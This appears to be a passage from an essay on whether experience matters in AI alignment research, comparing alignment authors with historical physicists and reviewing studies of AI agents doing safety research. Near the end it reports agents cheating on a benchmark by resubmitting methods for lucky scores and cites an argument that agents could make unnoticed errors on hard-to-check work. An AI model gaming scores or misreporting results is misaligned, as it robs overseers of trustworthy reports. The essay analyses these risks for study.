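| *Learned Optimization* (2019) | Evan Hubinger, new graduate | Scott Garrabrant, about 4 years past his doctorate |
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | Evan Hubinger, about 5 years past his first degree | Ethan Perez, about 2 years past his doctorate |
| *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) | Jan Betley, jointly with others including Daniel Tan, a doctoral student | Owain Evans, 10 years past his doctorate |
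| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Chen Yueh-Han, research fellow | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a few years past a doctorate in neuroscience |

Six of the eight papers had at least one first author without a doctorate. That count alone doesn't show that youth helps, because it has the same base-rate problem as lists of young physicists. If three-quarters of alignment researchers have no doctorate, they would write six of every eight papers even if they were no better than the rest.

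The authors were not all beginners either. Irving came to alignment after a long career that included work on computer graphics and physical simulation. Christiano had trained in theoretical computer science and Amodei in biophysics. Like the physicists who moved into biology, they brought skills from older subjects.

The last authors in the table were mostly less experienced than the mentors of the 1920s. When Heisenberg wrote his 1925 paper, Born was 19 years past his doctorate and Sommerfeld over 30. Only Russell had comparable experience. Five of the eight papers had a last author at most seven years past a doctorate.

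People have written influential alignment papers without experienced mentors, but that doesn't show that mentors are unnecessary. The table lists only successes, so it can't show how many beginners worked for a year on a poor problem because they had no mentor to warn them. Influence is also a weak test of quality in a field that has few ways to find out which of its ideas are right.

Alignment has so few veterans that studies of the field treat people as "experienced" when nearly all of them would be beginners in most sciences. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 "experienced" researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Baig and colleagues chose their ten raters for their experience, which ranged from six months to four years.

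### Do older researchers resist alignment?

Alignment is too new to have many senior researchers who could block ideas within the field. Planck's principle therefore applies mainly to established machine learning, whose senior figures might dismiss alignment or keep it out of conferences and departments.

There is some evidence that senior researchers were more sceptical of alignment research. In a survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts from June to August 2022, those with five years' experience or less tended to be more worried about advanced AI than their seniors and more sympathetic to alignment research. The size of the gap varied by question.

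Among the 97 machine learning researchers interviewed in early 2022, however, age made little difference to whether people accepted the arguments for AI risk, and those who rejected them were, if anything, a couple of years younger. People who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, which combines how many papers someone has published with how often others cite those papers. Only 39% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and senior people were more likely to have heard of it.

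Both sets of data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what senior researchers think now. They also measure opinions, not whether senior researchers obstruct safety work. The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences has grown rapidly, which would be surprising if senior reviewers were keeping the subject out.

Several of the best-known AI researchers have also turned to safety late in their careers. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, when he was 54. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, shifted his research towards safety that year, at 59, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI systems.

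These three are counterexamples to the claim that old scientists don't change their minds, but they can't show how common such changes are. Yann LeCun, who is between Hinton and Bengio in age and shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI will threaten humanity's existence. Scientists of similar age and standing in the same field took opposite sides, as Kirwan and Priestley did on phlogiston.

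Hinton fits Messeri's explanation for why established geologists accepted plate tectonics first. At 75, with his reputation secure, he had much less to lose by announcing an unpopular view than a junior researcher at Google would have. Russell and Bengio have led research on the problem, while Hinton has mainly drawn public attention to it. Far fewer people would have listened to the same warnings from a 25-year-old.

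### AI agents as alignment researchers

Automation could change what the field needs from people of any age. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For comparison, the 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had spent at least a year in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They each had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

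The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, in an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could. The agents also had many more attempts, about 150 for each failure compared with roughly four human ideas. Suppose that every idea, human or AI, had been equally likely to be the best. The agents' chance of winning on all seven failures would still have been

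(150 ÷ 154.3)⁷ = 82%.

So the result shows that when ideas are easy to test, trying 150 of them works better than choosing a few carefully, not that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one. Skill in discarding bad ideas, one of the main things experience is supposed to provide, matters less when testing is easy.

Another part of the study is stronger evidence against the value of human guidance. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But the agents could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and researchers with twenty years' experience might have suggested better ideas.

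In an early test on a more powerful system, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent was working to raise that same score, so the result may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

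### Can AI judge research proposals?

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. To build the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had their raters discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

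Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Better models therefore don't automatically do better on this benchmark. But a model that guessed at random on 92 independent pairs would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 5.2 percentage points,

so scores between about 40% and 60% are hard to distinguish from guessing. The true uncertainty is larger, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

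Models also did worse than people because they focused on how well each proposal answered the question it was generated from. Baig and colleagues had told both the models and the researchers not to do this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but 60% on all 92 pairs, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

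The human score of 77% needs as much caution as the model scores. It applies to the clearest cases, after the researchers had discussed the proposals, which the models had no chance to do. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were good. TASTE therefore measures whether a model shares these researchers' preferences, not whether those preferences are correct.

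### Does automation make experienced judgement more valuable?

The case that it does rests on a division of labour. AI agents can improve a score once someone has decided what to measure, but people still have to decide, as frmsaul argues, which metrics are worth maximising and why. Suppose

value of a project = chance that the test measures something important × improvement on the test.

If agents raise the typical improvement from 20% to 80%, better judgement about what to test becomes four times as valuable. Raising the chance of choosing an important test from 50% to 70% would then add 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the expected improvement, instead of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

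Research in other fields also suggests that models are better at designing studies than at choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*) found that the newest models designed studies better than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human papers published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals lower, and the gap was widest on expected success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper were rated lowest. That could mean the ideas were bad, or that experts undervalue unfamiliar ideas, as Planck's principle would suggest.

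The case against starts with how quickly models are improving. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured skill in designing and interpreting experiments on eight machine learning problems. A separate AI agent did all the programming, so that coding ability wouldn't affect the results. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. Their measure was

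compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed,

where both times are those needed to reach the same score. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, as if it needed about 17 hours of computing to match what took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

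Part of what people call research taste has therefore already become easy to obtain. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves and chose ones with quick feedback, so they didn't test how well models choose problems. The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, also improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

A more basic objection is that good judgement may not come from years of work. None of these studies shows that senior alignment researchers choose better problems than junior ones. Baig and colleagues' raters had at most four years' experience, and they hardly agreed with each other before discussion. If automation makes judgement four times as valuable, an organisation should look for people who have good judgement, some of whom may be in their twenties.

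Experience may also fail to prevent the most dangerous mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks that are hard to check, AI agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, leaving everyone confident in a system that was not aligned. In Chen and colleagues' study, monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. Clear rules made that kind of cheating relatively easy to recognise. A flawed argument that a future system will be safe breaks no such rule, and even a reviewer with thirty years in machine learning has no experience with such a system.

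Automation could also make judgement scarcer by taking away the work that beginners learn from. Junior staff at Los Alamos handled well-specified parts of a larger problem, directed by experienced people, and AI agents can now do that kind of work in alignment for about $4 an hour.
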